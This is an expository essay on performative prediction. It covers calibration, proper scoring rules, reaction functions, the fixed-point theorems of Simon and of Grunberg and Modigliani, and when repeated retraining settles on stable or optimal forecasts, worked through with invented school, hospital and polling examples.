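# Calibrated forecasts that influence the outcomes they forecast

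## How publishing a forecast can change what happens

A probabilistic forecast gives the chance of an event as a number, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or a 60% chance that a patient will be back in hospital within a month. A rain forecast doesn't affect the rain, but forecasts about people often affect what happens because someone acts on them. A hospital that expects a patient to return may arrange extra care after discharge, which keeps the patient at home. A bank that rates a borrower as risky may charge more interest, which makes the loan harder to repay. The hospital and bank examples come from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on such forecasts. When an event depends partly on the forecast, it is not obvious what an accurate forecast would be, or whether one exists.

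Economists have argued for about a century about how publishing a forecast can change what happens. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts Oskar Morgenstern's claim, in his 1928 thesis, that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a prediction can make it false. Sociologists and philosophers later took up the question, and it has had its own literature in machine learning since 2020.

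### Calibration and squared error

A patient given a 30% chance of returning to the hospital either returns or does not, and neither result shows that the forecast was wrong. But many forecasts can be checked together, and they are calibrated if, among all the cases given forecast p, the event happens in a fraction p of them. Suppose a hospital makes a forecast for each of 1,000 patients on the day they leave, and locks the forecasts in a drawer.

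| Forecast chance of return | Patients | Patients who returned | Fraction who returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| 30% | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 60% |

The last column matches the first, so these forecasts are calibrated, though real counts would scatter a little around the forecasts. Perdomo, following the statistician Philip Dawid, treats calibration as the essential condition for a valid probabilistic forecast. But it is a weak condition. Of the 1,000 patients, 260 returned, so a forecaster who gave every patient 26% would also be calibrated but wouldn't help a nurse decide whom to visit.

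Squared error tells the two forecasters apart. Write y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not; the squared error of a forecast p is then (p − y)². Its average over many cases is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950, and lower is better. The forecasts in the table score 0.156, and the constant 26% scores 0.192. (Some authors put a minus sign in front, so that the score works as a reward and higher is better.)

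The Brier score also matters for a different reason, which has to do with honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of the event is q, but is free to report any number p. The squared error she expects is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Her report affects only the second term on the right, which is smallest, at zero, when p = q, so she does best by reporting what she believes. A reward is called a proper scoring rule if, when the forecast cannot affect the event, reporting one's true belief gives the highest reward on average. Penalising the absolute difference between p and y would not be a proper scoring rule, because a forecaster who believed 0.6 would expect a penalty of 0.6(1 − p) + 0.4p, or 0.6 − 0.2p, and would do best by reporting 1.

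The algebra assumes that q stays fixed as p varies. Most work on scoring rules assumes this too, according to Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. They found it stated explicitly in a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, who assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event.

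### Private forecasts, published forecasts and the reaction function

Suppose the invented hospital now gives the forecasts to its nurses, who visit some of the patients in the 30% row and all of those in the 60% row. Suppose also that 50 of the 500 patients in the first row still return, but only 75 of the 300 in the second and 50 of the 200 in the third. The patients are better off, with returns down from 260 to 175, but the forecasts are no longer calibrated. Only 25% of the patients in the 60% row came back, and the Brier score has worsened from 0.156 to 0.164. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) describes the same problem in schools, where predictions that correctly identify students at high risk of not graduating appear to have been mistaken if the district then successfully helps those students.

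So a private forecast and a published one need separate treatment, even when the number is the same. A forecast counts as published here if someone who can affect the event can react to it. This can include a poll in a newspaper or a risk score that only one doctor sees.

The reaction function g(p) is the probability that an event happens if the forecast p is published. If nobody reads the forecast, or if the event is rain, g(p) is the same for every p. For the patients in the 60% row, g(0.6) is 0.25, because that forecast prompts a nurse to visit. If the hospital had published 10% for the same patients, no nurse would have visited and about 60% of them would have returned, so g(0.1) is about 0.6.

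Perdomo allows g to be any function, including one that jumps suddenly or rises in some places and falls in others. A published forecast p is correct when it equals the probability it brings about, so that g(p) = p. Such a p is a fixed point of g.

The reaction function g describes what would happen to the same patients under different forecasts, and a forecaster who gives high numbers to sicker people never observes that directly. After the nurses' visits, the 30% row and the 60% row both show a return rate of 25%, but the rows hold different patients, so the equal rates don't show that the forecast makes no difference. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) instead assign yes-or-no predictions at random, as a clinical trial assigns treatments, and compare outcomes between the two groups. In their simulations, about ten cases in each group were enough when the two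 outcome rates were far apart, but even 10,000 in each group could not reveal a difference when the rates were nearly equal. They acknowledge that random predictions may be costly or unethical in settings such as medicine, which is one reason g is usually unknown in practice.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" and illustrated it with an invented bank in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his story, the Last National Bank is sound in 1932 until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queues alarm other depositors, and within two days the bank is insolvent. Without the rumour, it would have lasted for years. Merton contrasts this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

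*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) describes the mechanism as a chain. One depositor believes that the bank is insolvent and withdraws. That withdrawal persuades a second depositor, who also withdraws. The two withdrawals persuade a third, and together the withdrawals cause the bank to fail. Each step makes the next more likely, so a small change in belief at the start can produce a large change at the end.

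Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at first but provokes behaviour that makes it true. Biggs finds the requirement that the belief start out false hard to apply in some cases. If police attack an unruly crowd because they think it violent, and the crowd fights back, it is hard to say whether the crowd was peaceable beforehand. He asks instead what a different belief would have caused. If the police would have held back and the crowd would have gone home, the belief is self-fulfilling in his sense, provided at least some of those involved don't realise that it caused the violence.

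Neither Merton's condition nor this last one of Biggs's fits probabilities very well. It is hard to call a forecast of 30% "false at first", and a doctor may know that her forecast changes the treatment. Simpler definitions work better for forecasts. A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it moves the outcome towards the forecast, and self-defeating if publishing it moves the outcome away.

Warnings are the usual examples of self-defeating forecasts. In Boeken and colleagues' Covid-19 example, a forecast of rising cases leads policymakers to introduce social distancing or vaccination, and many of the forecast cases never occur. Merton named this pattern the "suicidal prophecy", but he gave it only a footnote in 1948, and Biggs leaves it out of his chapter for lack of space. This seems a pity, since warnings are among the most useful forecasts.

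Usage varies between papers, and the differences can reverse a label. Boeken and colleagues reserve "self-fulfilling" for a forecast that causes itself to be correct, and their formal condition for "self-defeating" is that the forecast differs from the probability it brings about. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if nobody says anything, a newspaper puts the chance at 90%, and the resulting withdrawals raise it to 60%. The newspaper has pushed the outcome a long way towards its forecast, so the forecast is self-fulfilling in the plainer sense. By the formal condition it is self-defeating, because 0.9 is not 0.6. (Taken literally, the condition also covers a forecast that has no influence and is simply wrong.)

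The plainer sense needs a comparison, which for the bank is with publishing no forecast. Sometimes a forecast is always issued, as when a clinic scores every patient who comes in. One can then compare different forecasts with each other, much as Biggs compares beliefs. The pattern is self-fulfilling where g rises with p, because a higher forecast then makes the outcome more probable, and self-defeating where g falls as p rises.

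### Outcome performativity

Philosophers of language call an utterance performative when saying it performs an action, as with "I apologise". Machine learning researchers borrowed the word for predictions that change what they predict. In their general theory, using a predictor can alter the data in almost any way. Most results about calibration concern a narrower case that Kim and Perdomo named outcome performativity, in which a forecast about a person changes that person's outcome, but not their recorded features or anyone else's outcome.

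The main example is the early-warning system that many American school districts use to estimate each student's chance of graduating. A low estimate may bring extra support and so change whether the student graduates. It cannot change the past test scores or demographic record used to make the estimate. Formally, each person has features x, the forecaster or decision-maker selects a prediction, and the outcome then happens with a probability that depends on both, so there is one reaction function for each kind of person.

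The restriction leaves out a good deal. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, give the case of a navigation app. After a concert the app tells drivers that a small country road is the fastest way home, many of them take it, and it jams. Any one driver's travel time depends on what the app told all the others, so no reaction function for that driver alone can describe the result. (A public forecast about a single event does not run into this problem. Merton's depositors influence one another constantly, but for one bank and one forecast g(p) can simply record where it all ends up.)

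The other large omission is people who change their features in response to the forecasting system. Loan applicants who know roughly how a bank scores them may alter their payment patterns before applying. The hospital has the same problem if, as Fybish and Susnjak suggest, patients exaggerate their symptoms because they have learnt that a high-risk score brings follow-up care. The relation between features and outcomes that the forecaster learnt from old records may then no longer hold.

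Even the school example fits only approximately. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a school's resources are finite, so helping one student can mean less help for another. This presumably matters more when the budget is tighter. It hardly matters for a letter home, but it could matter a lot for one-to-one tutoring with a fixed number of tutors.

### Three examples to compute with

Three invented cases have reaction functions simple enough to work through by hand. In each, everyone concerned is assumed to be alike, so the reaction function depends only on the forecast, not on the features x. Gower-Winter and Krempl study a model of this form, with one outcome probability for each of two predictions. They call it unrealistically simple but use it because its behaviour is easy to see and because more realistic models build on it.

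**Example A: dropout risk with gradual help.** A school publishes a probability p that a student will drop out, and gives more help the higher p is. The student then drops out with probability g(p) = 0.6 − 0.4p, the reaction function. This probability is 0.6 at a forecast of 0, when the student gets no help, and 0.2 at a forecast of 1, when the student gets all the help the school can offer. Each 10-point increase in the forecast lowers the risk by 4 percentage points.

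**Example B: dropout risk with a threshold.** The only help is tutoring, and the school gives the same tutoring to every student whose forecast is 0.5 or more. So g(p) is 0.7 for forecasts below 0.5 and 0.2 for the rest. The stylised epidemic model of Boeken and colleagues has almost the same shape. In that model, the authorities order distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases is above one half, and distancing always works.

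**Example C: survival with a threshold.** A hospital publishes a probability p that a patient will survive, and its doctors give a demanding treatment only when p is 0.5 or more, because they think other patients are unlikely to benefit. Here g(p) = 0.2 when p is below 0.5 and patients go untreated, and g(p) = 0.7 when p is 0.5 or more. These are the numbers of example B reversed, and everybody wants this event to happen. Fybish and Susnjak discuss a similar effect of mortality models in real hospitals, where a high predicted chance of death can lead clinicians to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the withdrawal can itself cause the death.

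## When a public forecast can match the outcome it causes

Morgenstern argued against public economic forecasts on the grounds that adjusting a forecast for people's reactions to it leads to an endless regress. Suppose an economist expects a glut of wheat and forecasts a sharp fall in its price. Farmers believe him and switch land to other crops, so the glut never arrives and the price holds up. If he had foreseen their reaction, he could have published a milder forecast, but the farmers would have reacted to that one too, and so on without end. The wheat story was already a stock example when the philosopher Roger Buck retold it in 1963. The economists Fritsche and Döpke credit Morgenstern with the most consistent version of this argument.

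Two replies appeared in 1954. The political scientist Herbert Simon, who according to Perdomo learnt of the problem from Friedrich Hayek, wrote about election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) wrote about market prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Both papers used a theorem from topology to show that, under fairly mild conditions, some forecast already allows for the reaction to it and so comes true when published. A forecaster who publishes that forecast need not keep revising it as people react.

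### A poll that allows for its own effect

Simon considered two ways a published poll might change votes. Some voters might switch to the candidate who is ahead (a bandwagon effect) or to the one who is behind (an underdog effect).

Suppose a candidate would win 52% of the vote if nobody published a poll, and would gain 0.2 percentage points for each point that a published poll puts her above 50%. A poll that puts her at 52% would raise her vote to 52.4%, so it would be slightly wrong. If the poll put her at 52.5% instead, she would win 52.5% and the poll would be correct.

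An underdog effect can even make a poll name the wrong winner. Suppose a pollster measures a candidate's support at 52%, but each point above 50% in the published poll loses her two points on election day, and each point below 50% gains her two. If he publishes 52%, she gets 48% and loses. If he publishes 50⅔%, she loses 1⅓ points and gets 50⅔%, so there is still one correct forecast despite the strong reaction.

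In the same example, the regress does not rule out a correct public forecast, which is 50⅔%. A pollster who starts at 52% and keeps replacing his forecast with the result it would have produced goes to 48%, 56%, 40%, 72% and 8%, moving further from 50⅔% each time. Buck had argued that correct public prediction is possible provided such a sequence converges. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that this was a tempting mistake and misread their theorem, which is about whether a correct forecast exists. A forecaster who knows the correct number can publish it first, even if repeated corrections would never lead to it.

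### The argument and its premises

For a single number, the argument has three premises:

1. The forecast and the outcome lie in the same bounded interval, endpoints included. Probabilities and vote shares always do, because both run from 0 to 1.
2. The outcome depends on the forecast through a fixed reaction function g. Whatever else affects the outcome stays the same whichever forecast is published.
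3. The function g is continuous, so a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome.

These conditions imply that at least one forecast p satisfies g(p) = p. The proof uses the difference h(p) = g(p) − p. At p = 0 the difference is g(0), which cannot be negative, and at p = 1 it is g(1) − 1, which cannot be positive. Since h is continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that h(p) = 0 for some p from 0 to 1, and therefore g(p) = p.

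The proof can be drawn on a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. Any unbroken curve across the square from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal where the forecast and outcome are equal.

Without bounds, continuity does not guarantee that a correct forecast exists. If people always pushed inflation one point above the central bank's forecast, their reaction would be continuous, but no forecast would be right. Prices have no natural ceiling, so Grunberg and Modigliani had to assume one. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) describes their model, in which the price of a commodity depends on what suppliers expect, and their expectations depend on the published forecast P. Solving the market's equations gives the price as p = R(P), where R corresponds to g. If R is continuous and bounded, some forecast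 P* satisfies R(P*) = P*.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to forecasts of several numbers at once. A poll of three candidates publishes three shares that add up to 100%, so each possible poll can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and so can each election result. The intermediate value theorem doesn't apply here, because one point in a triangle is not simply above or below another. Brouwer proved that any continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex region to itself maps at least one point to itself. (A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) So if the election result varies continuously with the published poll, at least one possible poll would match the result it causes. The same holds for a forecast of fifty prices that all affect one another, provided they stay within bounds.

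Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of predicting social events already arise in private prediction. An economist may well be unable to predict next year's wheat price even if he tells nobody, but they argued that publishing the forecast adds no further obstacle in principle.

### One correct forecast, none, or two

In example A the student drops out with probability 0.6 − 0.4p. A correct forecast solves p = 0.6 − 0.4p, so 1.4p = 0.6 and p = 3/7, or about 0.43. No other forecast is correct, because g falls as p rises and can cross the diagonal only once. If the school gives this forecast to 700 such students, about 300 will drop out. The outcome is therefore predictable, but the forecast is correct only for students who get the help that a forecast of 3/7 brings. With no help, about 420 of the 700 would drop out.

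Example B has no correct forecast. Any forecast below 0.5 leads to a dropout rate of 0.7, which is not below 0.5. Any forecast of 0.5 or more leads to a rate of 0.2, which is not 0.5 or more. The forecaster may understand the school perfectly, and she can say in private what each published number would lead to. She still has no single number to publish that will be right, and whatever she publishes will be out by more than 20 percentage points. Morgenstern's regress applies to her in full, since correcting 0.7 gives 0.2 and correcting 0.2 gives 0.7 again. (If she may choose at random between forecasts, she can be calibrated, at least approximately, even here.)

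Example C has two correct forecasts. A forecast of 0.2 is below the threshold, so the doctors withhold the treatment and 20% of the patients survive. A forecast of 0.7 is above it, so the doctors treat and 70% survive. Two hospitals with identical patients could publish different forecasts and both be right, and neither could tell from its own records that the other forecast was possible. The forecaster can be sure of being right, but the survival rate isn't settled until she chooses a forecast, and she can't choose between the two on the basis of correctness.

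Examples B and C both jump at 0.5, so both break the third premise, but only B lacks a correct forecast, because a jump causes this problem only when it is downwards. If g never falls as p rises, so that the reaction is self-fulfilling throughout, a fixed point exists however many jumps g has. Let S be the set of forecasts p for which g(p) ≥ p, and let s be the smallest number that no forecast in S exceeds. Since g never falls, g(s) ≥ g(p) ≥ p for every p in S, so g(s) ≥ s. Applying g to both sides gives g(g(s)) ≥ g(s), which means that g(s) is also in S and cannot exceed s. Therefore g(s) = s, and s is a correct forecast. In example C, s is 0.7.

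### Thresholds and individual choices

Unfortunately, downward jumps are likely when an agency acts on warnings. A school district with a fixed number of tutors needs a rule for allocating them, and a cut-off is the simplest. Similarly, in Kehrenberg and colleagues' loan example, a bank grants a loan if the applicant's predicted risk of default is below a threshold.

If the reaction function never meets the diagonal, the forecaster can still keep her error to about half the size of a jump or less. The function starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must jump over the diagonal somewhere. One end of that jump is no further from the diagonal than half the jump's size, and she can publish a number close to the jump on that side. In example B, the jump is 50 points, and the smallest error she can approach is 20 points.

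In *In short*, a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the cosmologist John Barrow (1998) called Simon's argument mathematically invalid because Brouwer's theorem cannot be applied to discrete systems such as choices. He is right about the exact theorem, since each voter chooses one candidate or another. But in an electorate of a million, one voter who changes her mind moves the result by only 0.0001 percentage points. If voters change their minds at different published figures, no jump is much bigger than that, and some forecast will be right to within any margin a newspaper could print. The objection is stronger where many people share one threshold, or where a single agency decides.

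Even then, a forecast that covers many agencies can be correct. Suppose a state has many schools like the one in example B, with thresholds spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, and publishes a single forecast p for all their students. As p rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the schools start tutoring one after another, and the state's dropout rate falls almost smoothly from 0.7 to 0.2. In this range the rate is 0.7 − 1.25(p − 0.3), which equals p at about 0.48. That forecast is right for the state, although it is wrong for every school because each has a rate of either 0.7 or 0.2. Perdomo reads the 1954 results as guaranteeing only that the average forecast matches the average outcome.

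Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, took up Grunberg and Modigliani's question with a model in which traders face uncertainty and all markets must balance at once. The main result is that a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data, even in economies that are otherwise well behaved. In those cases, some premise of the fixed-point argument must fail.

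### Whether a fulfilled forecast confirms the theory behind it

Philosophers also cared about these forecasts, which Buck called reflexive, because scientists test theories by their predictions, and a prediction that changes its own outcome makes a poor test. The wheat economist may have had an excellent theory of supply and demand, but the price stayed up only because he published his forecast. Buck dealt with such cases by separating normal conditions from conditions that the prediction has disturbed. The philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum endorsed this distinction in his *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"* (1963). He described two pitfalls for social scientists: spurious disconfirmation, in which a self-defeating prediction makes a sound theory look false, as with wheat, and spurious confirmation, in which a self-fulfilling prediction makes a false theory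 look sound.

The fixed-point theorems don't remove either pitfall, and they may make the second harder to notice. In example A, 60% of students would drop out if left alone, but the forecast of 3/7 comes true every year, so a head teacher could mistake 3/7 for the rate without intervention. Testing a theory of what happens under normal conditions requires a forecast that nobody acts on. Otherwise, the theory being tested has to include people's reactions.

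*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, a more hostile critique published in the philosophy journal *Inquiry* in 1982, argues that Simon's use of Brouwer's theorem is misplaced and that the burden of his proof is really "protosociological". The point seems to be that mathematics can show that a continuous function on an interval has a fixed point, but not that voters' reactions form such a function, which is the claim that matters. The article also objects to treating people's reactions to social knowledge as a strange irregularity, when they are an ordinary part of social life. Critics of Simon have also called the proof redundant, since experience already shows that published election forecasts can come true.

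Simon replied in the same issue and returned to the question in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). His theorem is conditional, so showing that it depends on a sociological assumption does not refute it. The theorem is also not quite redundant, because a pollster whose forecast came true may have been lucky, or his readers may have ignored him. But the critics are right that the theorem cannot establish its own premises, and someone has to check them case by case.

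### What the forecaster has to know

Even if a correct forecast exists, Palacio-Vera points out that finding it by Grunberg and Modigliani's method requires the forecaster to know the whole function R, including how far people will believe the forecast. Suppose the school in example A takes forecasts only half as seriously as the forecaster assumes, so that the true reaction function is 0.6 − 0.2p. The correct forecast is then 0.5. If she publishes 3/7 based on her assumption, about 51% of the students drop out.

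She may know that she doesn't know this. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) studies a forecaster who wants to minimise squared error and whose forecasts guide a policymaker. If the forecaster knows exactly how the policymaker will react, the best forecast allows for the reaction in full, and it is right on average. If the reaction is uncertain, the best forecast is generally biased. Example A shows the mechanism if p is now the forecast share of a large year group that will drop out. Suppose this share will be 0.6 − bp, where b is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6. The average b is 0.4, as before, and a forecast of 3/7 would still equal the average outcome. But the expected squared error is

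(1.4p − 0.6)² + 0.04p²,

where 0.04 is the variance of b. The second term grows with p, because a higher forecast brings in more help, and nobody knows how well the help works. The total is smallest at p = 0.42, which leads to an average dropout share of 0.432. The forecaster accepts a small bias in return for a less variable outcome, so a forecaster who simply wants to be as accurate as possible would not choose the fixed point.

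Small errors can also have lasting effects. Palacio-Vera describes Rothschild's 1964 extension of Grunberg and Modigliani's work, which uses the "cobweb" model of farm prices, where farmers decide how much to plant before they know the price, so prices can swing from year to year. Rothschild found that with a perfect public forecast, the price settles at equilibrium if the market is stable to begin with. With an imperfect forecast, the price never reaches equilibrium.

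Palacio-Vera's own model assumes that forecasters don't know how people form their expectations, and its results depend on how people respond to what they expect others to do. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who avoid the road they think will be busy. "Trackers" do the same, like depositors in a bank run. After each round, people adjust their expectations towards what just happened. If everyone is a hermit and the adjustment is only partial, the swings shrink and the group settles at a division determined by people's own costs and benefits. Anyone who can predict that division in private can also publish an accurate forecast of it, even if the public only half believes the forecast. This result is encouraging, but it applies only to where traffic eventually settles, and drivers presumably want a forecast for the next morning.

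With trackers the position is reversed. Nobody can make a reliable private forecast, because the outcome depends on expectations that may shift abruptly, but a public forecast that everyone believes comes true whatever it is. In effect g(p) = p for every p, and every forecast is a fixed point. This depends heavily on credibility. If a forecaster announces that 7/8 of the group will cooperate, and she knows that the real share will be half of whatever she announces, her public forecast is false and her private forecast of 7/16 is correct. Palacio-Vera concludes that partial belief rules out a correct public forecast for trackers. (Taken literally, a forecast of zero would still come true.)

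Past data may not reveal g either, because g can change when forecasters change their methods. The economist Robert Lucas made the best-known argument of this kind in 1976. He argued that the relationships economists measure under one policy depend partly on what people expect, so they may not hold under another. Perdomo considers the problem of self-altering forecasts central to this critique. Similarly, if voters learn that a pollster now adjusts his published figures for the bandwagon effect, they may react differently to the same figure, and the reaction function he estimated from earlier elections would be out of date.

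If the forecaster does know g, and it is continuous, she can easily find a correct forecast for a single number. She first works out g(0.5). If the answer is above 0.5, there is a fixed point between 0.5 and 1, and if it is below, there is one between 0 and 0.5. She then tests the middle of that half in the same way, and after ten rounds she has the number to within 0.001, all before publishing anything. Kehrenberg and colleagues make a similar point about predictive models, that someone who knows the reaction well enough to simulate it can try as many versions as they like without affecting the real world.

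If she doesn't know g, she would have to estimate it by experiment, which a national election doesn't allow because the same voters face the same choice only once. Simon, and Grunberg and Modigliani, proved that a correct forecast exists, but as Perdomo notes, they did not address how to find one efficiently.

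## Retraining until forecasts settle, and why the settled forecast may not be the best

A forecaster who doesn't know the reaction function can publish a forecast, see what happens, and fit a new forecast to the results. Many organisations already retrain their predictive models this way because the data keep drifting away from the model. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the model may itself cause the drift, and asked when repeated retraining leads to a model that needs no further change. Their paper began the machine-learning literature on the subject.

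### Stable and optimal models

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. A model has parameters, written θ, such as the weights it gives a student's test scores and absences. Training means searching for the θ with the lowest average loss on the data, where loss is a measure of error such as squared error.

Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed source with a distribution map, D. For each θ, D(θ) is the distribution of features and outcomes that arises when an organisation uses the model θ. The reaction function is a simple case. In examples A, B and C everyone is alike, so a model is a single number p, and under D(p) the outcome is "yes" with probability g(p). The map is more general because it also covers borrowers who alter their finances to please the bank. But D must stay the same over time, so that using the same model in two different years would produce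 the same distribution of data.

Write DPR(θ, θ′) for the average loss of the model θ′ on data from D(θ). Perdomo and colleagues call this the decoupled performative risk, because one model produces the data and the loss belongs to another. They then define three things:

- The performative risk of θ is PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ), the average loss of a model on the data that its own use produces.
- A model θ is performatively stable if DPR(θ, θ) ≤ DPR(θ, θ′) for every θ′. No rival does better on the data that using θ has produced, so retraining gives θ again.
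- A model θ is performatively optimal if DPR(θ, θ) ≤ DPR(θ′, θ′) for every θ′. No rival has a lower performative risk, each on the data that its own use would produce.

Stability is much easier to check than optimality. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, an organisation can use a model, retrain on the resulting data, and see whether it gets the same model. To know that a model is optimal, the organisation would have to know how every other model would perform on data that nobody has collected.

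With squared error and a single number, a forecast p is stable exactly when it is a fixed point, and it is therefore calibrated.

### Retraining on the three examples

Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimisation. In each round, the organisation uses its current model θ, collects the data, and then switches to the θ′ that minimises DPR(θ, θ′). In the examples, the next forecast is the frequency observed in the last round. If the groups are large enough for chance not to matter, this frequency is g(p).

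| Round | A, from 0.9 | B, from 0.9 | C, from 0.9 | C, from 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.504 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.398 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.441 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Eventually | 0.429 | 0.2 and 0.7 in turn | 0.7 | 0.2 |

In example A, each round's forecast lands on the other side of the fixed point, 3/7, and 0.4 times as far away as the last, so the school's forecast is within 0.001 of it after seven rounds. But each round has to wait until a group of students has graduated or dropped out. Kehrenberg and colleagues doubt that methods needing this much data are practical unless a simulation can supply it easily.

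In example B, the forecast never settles, and the school tutors everyone one year and nobody the next. In example C, the forecast settles almost at once, on whichever side of the threshold it started. If a hospital starts by forecasting few survivors, few patients will survive, and the outcomes will keep matching the forecast.

### Why a weak enough reaction settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if the reaction is weak enough for the shape of the loss. The condition involves three quantities:

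- ε is the strength of the reaction. If two models differ by a distance d, the distributions they produce differ by at most εd. The paper measures this difference by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For a yes-or-no event it is the difference between the two probabilities, so in the examples ε is the steepest slope of g.
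- β is the smoothness of the loss. If the data move by one unit, the slope of the loss (as a function of θ) changes by at most β. The same limit applies if θ moves by one unit.
- γ is the curvature of the loss. A loss is strongly convex if it curves upwards everywhere at least as much as γθ²/2, so that it forms a bowl with a single lowest point.

Retraining settles on a single model if ε < γ/β. If two models are a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most εd, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most βεd. When the average loss has curvature at least γ, changing its slope by s moves its lowest point by at most s/γ, so after retraining the two models are at most (εβ/γ)d apart. Since ε < γ/β makes εβ/γ less than 1, each round brings any two models closer, and all starting models converge to the same one.

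For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is that the slope of g always lies strictly between −1 and 1. Example A has a slope of −0.4, which is why the error shrank to 0.4 of its size in each round. If the reaction function were 1 − p, which has a slope of −1, retraining from a forecast of 0.9 would alternate between 0.1 and 0.9 forever, even though 0.5 is stable.

Whether retraining settles also depends on the curvature of the loss. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is a straight line, βyθ, for θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is always εθ. A straight line has its lowest point at one end of the range. If θ starts slightly above zero, y is positive, so retraining moves θ to −1. That makes y negative, so the next retraining moves θ to 1. Retraining keeps jumping between −1 and 1 however small ε is. They also show that retraining can fail to settle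 if the loss is strongly convex but not smooth.

Retraining may not settle when a condition is broken, but it still can. Example C has a jump, so no finite ε describes it, yet retraining settles within one round. A stable model can also exist when retraining would not find it. If the parameters lie in a closed and bounded set, a continuous and convex loss and any finite ε are enough to ensure that a stable model exists, much as in the fixed-point theorems of 1954.

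The paper tests retraining on a simulated bank, using 18,357 real loan records. The bank predicts defaults, and applicants respond by changing three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer. These changes do not affect whether they would default, so this is not outcome performativity. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and did not settle when ε was large. But by the paper's calculation, the condition that guarantees settling, ε < γ/β, held only in the run with ε = 0.01.

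### The forecast with the lowest squared error

When the forecast cannot affect the event, the expected squared error q(1 − q) + (p − q)² is lowest at p = q. When it can, q becomes g(p), and the performative risk is

PR(p) = g(p)(1 − g(p)) + (p − g(p))².

The first term is now partly under the forecaster's control. It is largest when the event has a 50% chance of happening and smallest when the event is nearly certain either way. She can reduce her error by making the event more predictable, even if this makes the forecast slightly wrong.

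In example A, the risk is 0.6 − 1.6p + 1.8p², which is lowest at p = 0.444. The student then drops out with probability 0.422, so this forecast is about 2 percentage points too high. Its risk is 0.2444, compared with 0.2449 at the stable forecast of 0.429. The slightly higher forecast brings the student more help, which moves the dropout rate further below one half.

The difference is too small for a school to notice. With 700 students a year, chance alone would typically move the observed rate by about 2 points, more than the gap between the two forecasts. But the gap is small partly because the stable forecast, 3/7, is close to one half. At any fixed point where g is smooth, the slope of the performative risk is g′(p)(1 − 2p), where g′ is the slope of g. This is zero only if g′(p) = 0 or p = 1/2. Suppose the dropout rate at another school is 0.3 − 0.3p. The stable forecast is 0.231, but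 the risk is lowest at a forecast of 0.281, where 21.6% of students drop out.

In example B, no forecast is stable, but 0.5 is optimal. Its squared error is 0.25 whether or not the student drops out, and every other forecast has a higher expected squared error. Perdomo and colleagues reach the same answer in a more extreme version, in which the event is certain below the threshold and impossible above it. In B, students with a forecast of 0.5 get tutoring, and 20% drop out. With a forecast of 0.499 they get no tutoring and 70% drop out, but the expected squared error is almost the same, at 0.2504.

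Example C has two stable forecasts, 0.7 with a risk of 0.21 and 0.2 with a risk of 0.16. The second has a lower risk because death without treatment is more predictable than survival with it. The optimal forecast is therefore 0.2, under which 80% of patients die, so a low squared error does not imply a good outcome.

### When retraining settles on the worst forecast

Perdomo and colleagues showed that the distance between stable and optimal models is at most 2Lε/γ if the loss is strongly convex and changes by at most L when the outcome changes by one unit. In example A, with L = 1, this bound is 0.4. The true distance is 0.016, so the bound is correct but covers a large part of the scale.

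Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed that a stable model can perform badly despite the bound. They constructed problems with a strongly convex loss in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of all, and the gap between it and the best model can be arbitrarily large. They compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear their own views confirmed but cannot tell whether those views make sense outside.

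Their proof uses a special loss, but squared error can behave the same way. Suppose a teacher publishes a probability p that each student in a class will pass an exam, and the forecast affects how hard they work, so that each passes with probability 0.1 + 0.8p. (Miller and colleagues mention that a low forecast may discourage a student from studying.) If she starts at 0.9, retraining gives 0.82, 0.756 and 0.705, and converges to 0.5. Half the class then passes, so her forecast is calibrated. But the performative risk is 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p², which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. If she had published 1, 90% would have passed, and if she had published 0, 10% would have, with a squared error of 0.1 in either case.

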